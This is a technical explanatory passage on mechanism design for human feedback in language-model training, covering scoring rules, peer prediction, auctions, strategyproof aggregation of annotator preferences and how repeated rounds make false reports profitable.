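Annotators can report how sure they are as well as which answer they prefer. Suppose an annotator believes with probability $p$ that an expert will prefer answer A, and reports $q$. The expert then gives a verdict $x$, which is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the provider deducts $(q-x)^2$ dollars from the annotator's pay. The expected deduction is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (p-q)^2 + p(1-p)$$

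The annotator cannot control the last term. The first term is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so an honest report is best, and a false one costs the annotator $(p-q)^2$ on average. This is the quadratic scoring rule, the best-known proper scoring rule. Hao and Duan's rule of cutting annotators' weights in proportion to their squared errors relies on the same calculation.

Squaring the error is essential. An annotator who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to lose 21 cents by reporting 0.7 and 30 cents by reporting 1. If the provider deducted the plain distance $|q-x|$ instead, the annotator would expect to lose 42 cents by reporting 0.7 and only 30 cents by reporting 1.

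The rule gives annotators little reason to read closely matched answers. An annotator who skips the reading and reports 0.5 loses 25 cents, only 4 cents more than the average loss of one who reads both answers and arrives at a probability of 0.7. If annotators value the effort of reading at five cents, the provider would have to raise the stake to at least $1.25 per judgement.

The method also requires the verdict $x$. When no expert is available, another annotator's choice could serve as $x$, but annotators would then report what they expect a colleague to choose, which may differ from their own preference.

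### Comparing annotators with each other

The simplest way to use a colleague's choice is to pay both annotators when they agree. This can work if neither answer is more likely beforehand. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) gives an example in which two people win 1 if their reports match and lose 1 if they don't. An annotator who makes the effort to look and reports honestly can expect 0.54, one who guesses 0, and one who looks and then lies −0.74.

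When one answer is the clear favourite, paying annotators for agreement encourages everyone to choose it. Suppose people who prefer A think there is a 90% chance that a colleague will choose A, while people who prefer B put the chance at 60%. The second group still thinks a colleague is more likely to choose A than B, so they expect to earn more by reporting A.

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, corrects this by treating each report as a forecast of the colleague's choice. Reporting B counts as forecasting a 60% chance that the colleague chooses A, and reporting A counts as forecasting 90%. The provider scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. An annotator who prefers B believes the chance is 60%, so under the quadratic rule, falsely reporting A costs them an average of $(0.9-0.6)^2$, or 9% of the stake. Honest reporting therefore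 earns both groups the most on average, provided that the colleague is honest too.

The provider must know the 90% and the 60% in advance. The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids this by asking annotators to give their own answer and predict how common each answer will be. It rewards accurate predictions, as well as answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. In the example, someone who prefers B expects 40% of colleagues to choose B but expects the average prediction to be only 22%, so B seems likely to earn the reward. However, annotators have to answer an additional question for every judgement.

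Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2018), in *A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations*, replace the extra question with statistics from many similar tasks. Two annotators still earn a reward only if they agree, but they earn more for agreeing on an answer that people rarely agree on. Their proof assumes that everyone's answers to a question come from the same distribution. Where tastes differ widely, they suggest first sorting people into groups with more similar tastes.

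All these payments make honesty an equilibrium, but usually not the only one. For example, if all annotators always choose the answer on the left, they agree without having to read anything. Kamble and colleagues note that in the original form of peer prediction, some equilibria of this kind pay more than honesty.

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh's 2013 remedy is to pay two annotators a bonus if they agree on a question they both answered, and deduct the same amount if their answers to two different questions agree. People who always choose the left-hand answer agree in both cases, so they earn nothing. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends the idea to questions with more than two possible answers. Under its Correlated Agreement mechanism, no equilibrium pays more than honesty, and honesty pays more than any strategy that skips the work. *Peer Prediction for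 Learning Agents* (2022) shows that annotators who learn from their past payments in certain ways eventually report honestly under this mechanism.

### A bonus and a penalty for comparisons

The remedy of 2013 assumes that all questions are alike beforehand. Comparisons are not, because the answers to some of them make others more or less likely. If people prefer A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, turn this pattern into a payment:

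1. The first annotator compares A with B.
2. The provider picks a third answer, C. A second annotator compares C with B, and a third compares C with A.
3. Each report counts as $+1$ if the annotator prefers the answer named first in step 1 or 2, and as $-1$ otherwise.
4. The first annotator receives a bonus for matching the second report and a penalty for matching the third.

With the three reports written as $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, the payment is

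$$s_1 s_2 - s_1 s_3$$

An annotator who prefers A to B can infer that A is probably a strong answer and B a weak one, so other people should rank C above B more often than above A. Suppose the annotator puts these chances at 0.7 and 0.4. The expected value of $s_2$ is then $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, and that of $s_3$ is $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$. The expected payment is $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$ for the honest report, $s_1 = 1$, and $-0.6$ for the false report, $s_1 = -1$. Choosing at random earns 0 on average.

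The payment can also be seen as a test of whether the three reports fit together. Suppose the first annotator reports A over B. The payment is 2 if the others' reports put C between A and B, −2 if the three reports form a circle (A over B, B over C and C over A), and 0 otherwise. A false report makes circles more likely. The provider can add 2 to every payment so that nobody owes money. This doesn't affect the incentives, but it means paying guessers as well.

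Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting is strictly best for each annotator if the others are honest. They also prove that no other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy pays more than honesty. Only one pays as much, in which everyone reports the opposite of what they think, and a few questions with known answers would reveal it.

The provider doesn't have to know the 0.7 or the 0.4, and each annotator has to compare only one pair. But the provider does have to collect suitable third comparisons, which could multiply the number of pairs by up to six.

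The proof requires strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then an even larger majority than either must prefer A to C. For example, if 60% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, more than 70% must prefer A to C. The Bradley-Terry model always has this property. The proof also assumes that people are similar enough that it doesn't matter who makes which comparison.

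The second assumption fails when tastes are polarised. Chen and colleagues give the example of phone buyers, some of whom want the latest technology while others want something cheap and stable. If the payment of someone in the first group depends on two people in the second, the chances might be 0.4 and 0.7 instead of 0.7 and 0.4. That person would then earn −0.6 for answering honestly and 0.6 for lying. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for the quality of language-model answers, on which people broadly agree. It is less safe for a chatbot's style and tone.

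The researchers tested the payment on the sushi preferences of 249 people, each of whom had ranked ten kinds. They chose women of similar age and background to avoid large differences in taste. More than 75% of them would have earned a positive amount with their real rankings, compared with only about half with random reports. The payment still worked when the researchers selected people less strictly, but nobody in the test received the money or had a reason to lie.

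### Annotators who dislike risk

These guarantees concern the average payment, but an annotator may care about something else. Someone who needs to earn a certain amount to keep an account open might choose a report that pays less on average but is more likely to reach that amount. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) therefore require that, for any amount, an honest annotator be at least as likely as a dishonest one to earn at least that much. They found that no existing peer-prediction payment met this requirement without strong assumptions.

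A lottery is an easy way to do this. The *Carrot and Stick* payment lies between −2 and 2, so the provider can turn it into a chance of winning a fixed prize, from 0% for −2 to 100% for 2. In the example, honesty gives a 65% chance of the prize and lying gives 35%, so anyone who wants the prize should be honest. But a lottery adds luck to the payments, which makes them a less reliable measure of who worked carefully. For questions with two possible answers, Zhang and colleagues designed another mechanism that loses less of this information.

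Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, propose paying annotators who rank several answers at once according to how many pairs they put in the same order as another annotator chosen at random. They prove the stronger guarantee for a broad class of ranking models, and their mechanism allows for some differences between annotators.

### When annotators agree without reading

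Annotators can still coordinate on something easier to judge than quality. Suppose they all choose the longer answer. Their reports are perfectly transitive, so they earn a high payment under *Carrot and Stick*. If A is longer than B and the length of C is random, C is longer than B two-thirds of the time and longer than A one-third of the time. The expected payment is $2 \times (2/3 - 1/3)$, or about 0.67. Annotators who read the answers and reported honestly earned 0.6 in the earlier example and did more work.

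The proof doesn't rule this out because it assumes annotators have only their own preferences to base a report on. They wouldn't need to agree on it beforehand, either. Length is an obvious criterion for tired annotators to fall back on, and once most of them use it, the rest earn more by doing the same.

Even occasional checks are valuable. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied settings such as student grading, where a teaching assistant can mark some of the work reliably. Their simple scheme compares annotators with the trusted evaluator at random and otherwise pays them unconditionally. It gave stronger incentives with less checking than a large set of peer-prediction mechanisms. So a provider with some trustworthy answers should probably work on hiding them well first, and only then start comparing annotators. On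 questions of taste, though, the trusted evaluator's answer is just another opinion.

Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, put effort and honesty into one model. The provider offers a payment, and annotators decide both whether to do the work and whether to report truthfully. The assumptions about preferences match those used to train reward models. They define three properties that a good payment should have:

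- **Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility.** As the name suggests, reporting without having read the answers should not be an equilibrium.
- **ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility.** This is a form of truthfulness in equilibrium.
- **Effort Competitiveness.** This concerns whether effort is worthwhile compared with the alternatives.

A flat wage gives annotators no reason to make an effort. The *Carrot and Stick* payment is truthful in equilibrium but seems to lack the first property. If everyone else guesses, every report earns an average of zero, so nobody gains by reading. Golden questions with a large enough bonus avoid this problem because an annotator's pay doesn't depend on what other annotators do. Manyika and colleagues propose a new payment, Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" has all three properties.

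### Buying training data by auction

A provider could also let annotators compete on price. In a Vickrey auction for work, each bidder names the lowest price they would accept. The lowest bidder gets the job but is paid the second-lowest bid. If the bids are 10, 12 and 15 cents, the lowest bidder does the work for 12 cents. Bidders cannot raise their own pay by asking for more, so their best bid is their true price. But the auction reveals only the price each bidder would accept, and annotators who guess can accept the least because guessing takes the least effort.

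*VickreyFeedback* (Zhang and Duan, 2024) applies the idea to the answers that people or AI judges compare. The sellers are four language models. Each submits an answer and a statement of its quality, and the paper uses the answer's length as that statement. The provider buys the two best answers and pays both sellers according to the quality of the second-best. The two answers form a preference pair for training.

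Zhang and Duan say that honest bidding is a dominant strategy, but their payment rule doesn't have that property if sellers can misstate quality. Suppose the four stated qualities are 100, 80, 60 and 40, so the top two sellers receive 80 each. If the second seller claims 99 instead, both receive 99. The second seller's own statement sets the price, which a Vickrey auction is supposed to avoid. Paying both winners according to the third-highest quality would remove that problem, but the third seller could still win by claiming 101. When quality means length, the provider can count the words, but sellers will write longer answers.

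The experiments assume honest sellers, so they test whether the data is good value, not whether annotators report honestly. They use a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers already scored by GPT-4. The usual method pairs the best answer with a random other answer, while the auction pairs it with the second best. With a quarter of the data, models trained on the auction's pairs did better against the starting model than those trained on the usual ones. With all the data, this advantage disappeared, because the auction's pairs contain few bad answers to learn from. Giving more weight to pairs with a large difference in quality brought the results level again. The auction may therefore help a provider with a small budget.

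### Annotators who would rather steer the model

All these payment schemes assume that annotators want money and have no other interest in the result. Chen and colleagues state that their scheme does not cover people who want to distort the ranking. *How Humans Help LLMs* considers only annotators who answer randomly to save effort. But *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that annotators who understand how the provider combines their reports may have reason to steer the model.

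A payment stops annotators from lying only if lying costs them enough. Anna believes there is a 0.6 probability that answer A is better, but she wants to report 1. With one dollar at stake under the quadratic rule, this exaggeration costs her 16 cents on average, so she will exaggerate if influencing the model is worth more to her than that.

Under the *Carrot and Stick* payment, each lie in the example costs the annotator 1.2 units. If a unit is worth 10 cents, a company could get an annotator to falsely favour its product in 1,000 comparisons for $120. The provider could scale up the payments until each lie cost $5, but it doesn't know who is lying, so it would have to do this for everyone. Honest annotators would then earn an average of $2.50 per comparison, or $250,000 for 100,000 comparisons. The provider could offset this by cutting base pay, but an honest annotator would then sometimes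 lose more than $8 on a single comparison.

Golden questions are even easier to get around. The company's annotator can answer the obvious questions honestly, collect the bonus and lie only where the answer is debatable. Comparing answers with those of colleagues makes these lies costly as long as most colleagues are honest, but a group of annotators with the same aim will confirm one another's reports and earn the bonus.

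The payments work best in a large pool of annotators, where one report hardly changes the model and few people would give up even a small bonus to exaggerate. When a provider relies on a small group of experts, each has far more influence, so the same payment does less to discourage exaggeration.

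## Combining judgements truthfully without payments

An annotator who cares more about steering the model than about earning a bonus has no reason to lie if lying doesn't help steer it. Sun and colleagues remove the incentive to lie by charging annotators for their influence on the model. A provider that cannot charge annotators has to remove it through the rule that combines their reports.

### The median on a single scale

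Suppose a third annotator, Carla, joins Anna and Ben and puts the probability that answer A is better at 0.5. Anna still puts it at 0.6 and Ben at 0.2. If the provider trains on the median instead of the average, the result is 0.5. Anna would like a higher number, but reporting 1 doesn't change the median. She can move it only by reporting less than 0.5, which takes the result further from her own view. Ben would like a lower number, but he can move the median only by reporting more than 0.5, which takes it further from his. Carla has no reason to misreport because the median already matches her view.

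This works when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each annotator has an ideal result and likes results less the further they are from it on either side. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) showed that every truthful and efficient rule that treats annotators alike is then a median of their reports and some fixed votes that the provider sets in advance. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) describes these fixed votes as phantom voters. With two annotators, for example, one phantom vote at 0 makes the lower report win, which a provider might want if the reports measure how safe an answer is.

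The argument also requires annotators to care about the result itself. Hao and Duan show that the median is no longer truthful over many rounds if annotators want the provider to pick their own report.

### Several features at once

A reward model has to score answers on many qualities. Theorists usually describe each answer by a list of $d$ features, $\phi(x,y)$, and assume that an annotator's reward is a weighted sum of them, $\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$. The weights $\theta$ represent how much the annotator cares about each feature.

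*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses this model to study annotators who want to steer the outcome. Its simplest example has two annotators, two answers and two features, say accuracy and friendliness. Annotator 1 cares only about accuracy, with weights (1, 0), and annotator 2 only about friendliness, with weights (0, 1). Answer $a$ has the features (1/2, 1/2) and answer $b$ has (3/4, 0). The provider adds up the reported rewards and has the model give the answer with the higher total.

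| | True value to annotator 1 | True value to annotator 2 | Total if both are honest | Total if annotator 1 reports (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer $a$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Answer $b$ | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

If both annotators report honestly, $a$ wins. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike friendliness, the two annotators' friendliness weights cancel out and $b$ wins. Annotator 1's utility then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while annotator 2's falls from 1/2 to 0.

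Choosing the outcome that is best for the worst-off annotator, as the 2024 method MaxMin-RLHF does under the max-min rule, doesn't prevent this. If annotator 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2) instead, honest reports again lead to $a$, which is worth 1/2 to each annotator. After the same lie, $a$ appears to be worth 0 to annotator 1, so the method switches to $b$.

One annotator can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten people care only about accuracy and an eleventh cares only about friendliness, each with a weight of 1. Answer $a$ has 0.99 units of accuracy and no friendliness. Answer $b$ has no accuracy, 0.01 units of friendliness and 0.999 units of length, which nobody values. If everyone reports honestly, $a$ wins with a total value of 9.9. If the eleventh annotator instead claims to value only length, with a weight of 10, $b$ appears to be worth 9.99 and wins, although its true total value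 is 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that a single strategic annotator can destroy almost all social welfare.

Annotators don't have to state any weights to do this. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone with a weak preference for long answers sometimes picks the shorter one, so an annotator who always picks the longer one appears to care a lot about length. The provider could block this example by scaling everyone's weights to the same size. That would not help in the two-annotator example, where, even after scaling, a report of (1, −1) cancels enough of the friendliness weight for $b$ to win.

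### Taking the median of each weight

The obvious way to extend the median to several features is to take it separately for each one. This coordinate-wise median is truthful if each person wants the chosen point as close as possible to their own ideal point. According to *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026), when there are two features and an odd number of people, it also has the best worst case among deterministic truthful rules that treat everyone alike.

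But annotators care about which answers the model gives, not about how close its weights are to theirs. Suppose three annotators judge the same answers $a$ and $b$, with weights on accuracy and friendliness of (1, 0.4), (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 1). The median weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so $a$ scores 0.5, $b$ scores 0.45, and the model gives $a$. Annotator 1 prefers $b$, which is worth 0.75 to them against 0.7 for $a$. Because the model can be more accurate only by being less friendly, annotator 1 can gain by claiming not to care about friendliness, which lowers the median friendliness weight to 0 and makes the model give $b$.

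The median can also miss what everybody wants. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) gives the example of three people at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). If these were reward weights, each annotator would care about one feature, but the combined reward would score all answers the same.

### The worst case for any truthful rule

Changing the rule would not solve the problem in general. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that if voters may rank three or more possible winners in any order, the only truthful deterministic rule is a dictatorship, which always picks the same voter's favourite. Single-peaked preferences avoid this result because they rule out many rankings.

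Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem to fine-tuning by treating the choice of a model as an election. In their setup, there is one prompt and each answer has its own feature, so annotators' weights can express any ranking of the answers. Each of the $k$ annotators values their favourite answer at 1, their second favourite at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0. Any truthful, deterministic training method must then either be a dictatorship or allow at most two answers to ever win.

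- **Dictatorship.** Suppose the dictator ranks answer 1 first and answer 2 second, while everyone else ranks answer 2 first and answer 1 last. The model gives answer 1, which has a total value of about 1. Answer 2 would have been worth almost $k$.
- **Two possible winners.** If there are at least four answers, everyone may agree on two favourites that can never win. The model then gives an answer that is worth almost nothing to anybody.

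With $k$ annotators, a truthful rule therefore achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case. The average annotator then loses at least $(k-1)/k$, on a scale where a favourite answer is worth 1. With ten annotators, the rule may achieve only a tenth of the best possible welfare.

This worst case is a particular combination of tastes and answers, which might never arise in practice. The bound means that no truthful rule can guarantee more than $1/k$ for every combination, but such a rule could still do well on the preferences that real annotators have. When the dictator disagrees with everyone else, a simple vote would find the right answer, but annotators could manipulate the vote in other cases.

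### Rules that use randomness

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the bound to rules that involve chance, but their proof has a gap. It relies on a later theorem of Gibbard's, which they describe as reducing every truthful random rule to a mixture of dictatorships and rules with only two possible winners. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013) point out in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* that the theorem also allows other rules that depend on only one voter's ballot, such as tossing a coin between that voter's two favourites.

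The coin toss exceeds the bound in the case meant to prove it, where every annotator has a different favourite but all have the same second favourite. With ten annotators, the coin toss picks the shared second favourite half the time and achieves an average total of about 5.5 out of 10, while the bound would limit it to 1.

A different example might still establish the bound, since the answer everyone likes could be further down their lists, but the bound cannot hold in this form if the number of answers is fixed and everyone's values run from 0 to 1. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found a truthful random rule that always achieves at least $0.37\,m^{-3/4}$ of the best total for $m$ answers, however many people vote. For 16 answers that is 4.6%, which is more than $1/k$ with 22 or more annotators. The guarantee has little practical use for a language model, which has an enormous number of possible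 answers.

Requiring efficiency as well, meaning that a rule never picks an answer when everyone prefers another, leaves much less choice. According to *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024), a truthful and efficient rule that uses only rankings must be a random dictatorship. Such a rule picks an annotator at random and follows that person's choice, and it achieves a total of only 1 in the ten-annotator case. There is still no full description of the truthful random rules that also use the strength of people's preferences, as reward weights allow.

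### A cautious median

The algorithm that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, takes the median of each weight and allows for errors in estimating the weights. Each annotator compares $n$ pairs of answers, and the provider then does the following:

1. **Estimate.** For each annotator separately, find the weights $\hat\theta_i$ that make that person's recorded choices most likely under the Bradley-Terry model. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, or MLE.
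2. **Add a margin of error.** Form the set $C_i$ of all weights close enough to $\hat\theta_i$ to be plausible. The margin shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, and it is narrower for features on which the annotator's pairs of answers differed widely.
3. **Take medians.** Pick one list of weights from each annotator's set and take the median of each weight. All the possible picks together give a set $\mathscr{C}$ of plausible medians.
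4. **Assume the worst.** Score each possible model by its average reward under whichever weights in $\mathscr{C}$ are least favourable to it.
5. **Choose.** Train the model with the highest score.

Suppose the only feature is friendliness, which can range from −1 to 1, and three annotators' estimated weights on it are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.8. With a margin of 0.1 on each estimate, the plausible medians run from 0.1 to 0.3. These are all positive, so the provider makes the model as friendly as possible. With a margin of 0.3, the plausible medians run from −0.1 to 0.5. The provider can't tell whether the median annotator likes friendliness, so the cautious choice is to set it to 0.

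The annotator in the middle now has something to gain by exaggerating. If this person answers as if their weight were 0.8, the lowest plausible median becomes 0.5 and they get the friendly model they wanted. The algorithm is therefore only approximately truthful. With probability at least $1-\delta$, annotator $i$ gains no more by misreporting than

$$c\,\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

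where $c$ is a constant and $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly the annotator's comparisons cover the models that the provider could train. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the possible gain. However, $c$ includes a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward and is already about 150 for a reward of 5, so the bound may promise very little unless $n$ is large.

The coverage requirement is strict. Training a good model only requires data about answers like those of the best model. To rule out profitable lies, the provider also has to know how much each annotator would like every other model, because the other annotators may report anything and push the result anywhere. For example, if an annotator only compared answers of equal length, the provider couldn't learn from the data how much that person values brevity, and $\kappa_i$ would be very large. Annotators can't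 change $\kappa_i$ themselves, since it depends on which pairs they see, not on how they judge them. Guaranteeing approximate truthfulness in equilibrium would require less data, because the data would only have to cover the model that results when everyone is honest.

### How much welfare the median loses

The second guarantee concerns social welfare. If all annotators are honest, then with high probability the average annotator loses no more, compared with the best possible model, than

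$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; c\,k\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\kappa^*$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the data cover the best model. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the same bound for annotators who follow any dominant strategy. Such annotators may exaggerate how much they like a feature, but they never pretend to dislike one that they like, and exaggerating in the right direction only makes the median clearer.

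The part of the bound with $k$ in front comes from errors in the estimated weights. Going from 10 to 100 annotators makes this part about ten times larger if each annotator supplies the same number of comparisons. To keep it from growing, the provider would need 100 times as many comparisons from each annotator, which is 1,000 times as many in total.

The other part comes from using a median instead of an average. It shrinks as more annotators join, because the proof relies on the median of many people's weights being close to their mean. That is reasonable if tastes are spread evenly around the mean, but not in general. Suppose 60% of people slightly dislike humour, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% love it, with a weight of 1. The mean is 0.34, so humour would raise welfare. But the median is −0.1, so the model would be humourless however many annotators the provider asked.

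Groups of annotators can also manipulate the median. Suppose three annotators have the weights (3, −2), (−2, 3) and (−2, −2) for two features that range from −1 to 1. Both medians are −2, so the model sets both features to −1, and annotators 1 and 2 each get a utility of −1. If these two agree to report positive weights for both features, the model sets both to 1, and they each get a utility of 1. Annotator 3's utility falls from 4 to −4.

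### Features that move independently

These guarantees are compatible with the impossibility result only because Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the average features the provider can give the model form a hyperrectangle, which is a box in any number of dimensions. This means that the provider's choice for one feature must not limit its choices for the others. For example, the provider must be able to make the model as accurate as possible at any level of friendliness.

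When the possible feature values form a box, the provider sets each feature to its maximum if annotators' median weight on it is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. This is a separate majority vote on each feature. Each vote has only two outcomes, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, and annotators have nothing to gain from voting against a feature they like. In the impossibility proof, by contrast, each answer is a separate feature, and the model can give one answer more often only by giving others less often.

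Language models probably don't meet this assumption. A reply can't be both very short and very detailed, and a model that refuses dangerous requests more often tends to refuse some harmless ones too. Features taken from inside a neural network would be even less likely to vary independently. The KL penalty that providers normally add also makes the size of the median weight matter, not only its sign. A median annotator who slightly likes friendliness could then exaggerate to get a much friendlier model, even with perfect data.

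Chen and Wang (2026), in *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers*, show that the options for a truthful rule depend on the shape of the set of possible results. They study sets with a curved boundary, such as a disc, and assume people's rewards are linear, as in the fine-tuning theory. If a deterministic rule is truthful, respects unanimous agreement and always picks a point on the boundary, it must be a dictatorship. If the rule may also pick points inside the set, it can average people's ideal points. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, because an annotator's true ideal point adds more to their own reward than any other point they could report.

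Such a compromise keeps judgements truthful but gives the annotators less total value than they could have. Suppose one annotator values only accuracy, another values only friendliness, and the possible combinations form a disc of radius 1. Their ideal points are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average, (0.5, 0.5), has a total value of 1. The best point on the boundary, about (0.71, 0.71), has a total of 1.41, but no truthful rule that stays on the boundary and respects unanimity can choose it for these two annotators.

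### Voting question by question

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) avoids the box assumption by voting on questions instead of features. It assumes that the model will face a known set of questions, each with two possible answers. The provider uses each annotator's reported weights to work out which answer that person would choose, then settles each question separately. The provider can use a majority vote, a random draw among the annotators, or any other rule under which an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely.

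This is truthful even when features depend on each other, because an annotator's total reward is a sum over the questions and the annotator can influence each question only by voting for one of its two answers. Drawing an annotator at random for each question gives a random dictatorship. The provider can train a single model that matches the random dictatorship's average effect on each annotator, either exactly or as closely as desired.

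Ordinary RLHF fits a model to everyone's choices. When the training questions are representative of those the model will face, this has the same average effect as picking a random annotator for each question. It is also truthful if annotators would always choose the answer they prefer. Anna had a reason to exaggerate because she wanted the provider to train on exactly 0.6. An annotator with linear rewards wants the better answer every time, and can't exaggerate that preference when choosing between A and B.

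The equivalence requires the fine-tuned model to give each answer with the probability that the fitted Bradley-Terry model assigns to it. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, the provider always gives the highest-scoring answer, which is why annotator 1 gains by lying. Providers that tune a model strongly towards high scores are closer to that example, so the result offers limited reassurance about current practice.

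Random dictatorship can also lose almost all of the possible welfare. Suppose answer A is worth 0.01 to each of 99 people and answer B is worth 10 to one person. The random draw picks A 99% of the time, so the average total welfare is about 1.1, whereas always choosing B would produce 10. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that no fixed fraction of the best possible welfare is guaranteed.

The researchers found much smaller losses with real preferences, using data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers, the last from 2,387 annotators. Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the possible welfare in all four datasets, because minorities with strong preferences rarely faced large, nearly indifferent majorities. On the language-model data, some annotators would still have been worse off than with a model that chose at random, but this was also true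 of ordinary RLHF and of the model with the highest total welfare. The people in these datasets had no reason to lie, and the researchers treated the fitted weights as these people's true preferences.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) calls full truthfulness too restrictive a requirement and instead proposes a method that limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. The paper assumes that each group cares only about how often the model gives the group's favourite answer. Under that assumption, a group does best by naming its favourite honestly.

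All these guarantees are theoretical and apply to the offline setting, where the provider collects every judgement before training begins. Kleine Buening and colleagues cover conversations and other tasks with several steps, but still in the offline setting.

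## How repeated rounds make false reports profitable

A one-shot mechanism's guarantee of truthful reports usually doesn't carry over when a provider runs the mechanism every week, because the proofs assume that nothing happens after the report. A report can affect later rounds by changing what the annotator pays, which answers come up for comparison, how much weight the annotator's reports carry, and how the other annotators behave. Any of these effects can make a lie worthwhile even when it gains nothing in the current round.

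### Later prices

Suppose a group values each round's model at 10. In round 1, the provider charges 1 to any group that reports a value of at least 1. In round 2, it charges whatever the group reported in round 1, and the group can decline to buy. Neither price depends on what the group reports in the same round, so the group can't gain by lying in either round considered alone. Over both rounds, though, an honest group gains 9 and then 0, while a group that reports 2 in round 1 gains 9 and then 8.

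Economists call this the ratchet effect. The name comes from planned economies, where a factory that beat its production target got a higher one the next year, so managers held output back. Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole gave the classic analysis in 1985. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (2014) describes the effect as a failure of the revelation principle, the theorem that usually lets a designer consider only mechanisms in which people report truthfully. The theorem requires that the designer can commit to how each report will be used. People won't make a report that they expect the provider to use against them later.

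The effect breaks the VCG guarantee because any fee added to a VCG charge must not depend on the group's own reports, and a fee based on last month's report does. Auctions for annotation work have the same problem. In the Vickrey auction with bids of 10, 12 and 15 cents, the provider learns that the winner would work for 10 cents and can offer 10 instead of 12 next week. An annotator who expects this would do better to bid 11.9 cents.

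Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, studied a website that repeatedly sells advertising space to the same buyer. Suppose each space is worth 1 to the buyer, who refuses every price above 0.1. A seller with a standard learning algorithm will soon charge about 0.1. Its regret will be tiny, because 0.1 is the best fixed price against a buyer who refuses anything higher. But an honest buyer would have paid almost ten times as much, so low regret is not evidence that people are being honest.

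Amin and colleagues propose measuring a seller's loss as the gap between its revenue and what an honest buyer would have paid. They prove that this loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds under any pricing algorithm if the buyer cares as much about later rounds as about the current one. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) points out that even a single lie can bring the offers below half the buyer's true value. For example, a seller who searches for the right price by repeated halving starts at 0.5, and if the buyer refuses, searches only between 0 and 0.5 from then on.

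The simplest remedy is to set all prices in advance. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021) finds that the ratchet effect can eliminate everything a seller hoped to gain by adapting prices to past purchases. The effect need not appear when the goods are substitutes, as this month's model and last month's may be for a group that can keep using the older one. Providers that have to learn what a model is worth to each group can't fix every price at the start, so they need payment rules designed for many rounds.

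### Later comparisons

Three annotators are choosing a tone for a chatbot. Annotator 1 ranks the options A, B, C. Annotator 2 ranks them B, C, A, and annotator 3 ranks them C, A, B. They vote between A and B in round 1, then between the winner and C in round 2.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes honestly | A beats B | C beats A |
| Annotator 1 votes for B in round 1 | B beats A | B beats C |

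Annotator 1 likes C least, and avoids it by voting for B in round 1 despite preferring A. In a single vote between two options, nobody can gain by voting for the one they like less, so this lie helps only because another round follows. Annotator 1 gives up A for one round, so the lie makes sense for someone who cares mainly about the final model.

When a model is fine-tuned in rounds, its current version writes the answers that annotators compare next. If annotators reward brief answers in one round, most of the next round's answers will be brief, and a detailed one may hardly ever come up again. An annotator may therefore vote to influence which answers appear later instead of reporting which answer they prefer now.

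This can happen even when the rankings don't form a circle. Suppose annotator 1 prefers short answers to medium ones and medium ones to long ones. Annotator 2 likes medium best, then short, then long, and annotator 3 likes long best, then medium, then short. These preferences are single-peaked, which is the condition that makes the median truthful in one round. If everyone votes honestly, medium beats long in round 1 and then beats short in round 2. But if annotator 1 votes for long, their least favorite, in round 1, long wins and then loses to short, their favorite, in round 2.

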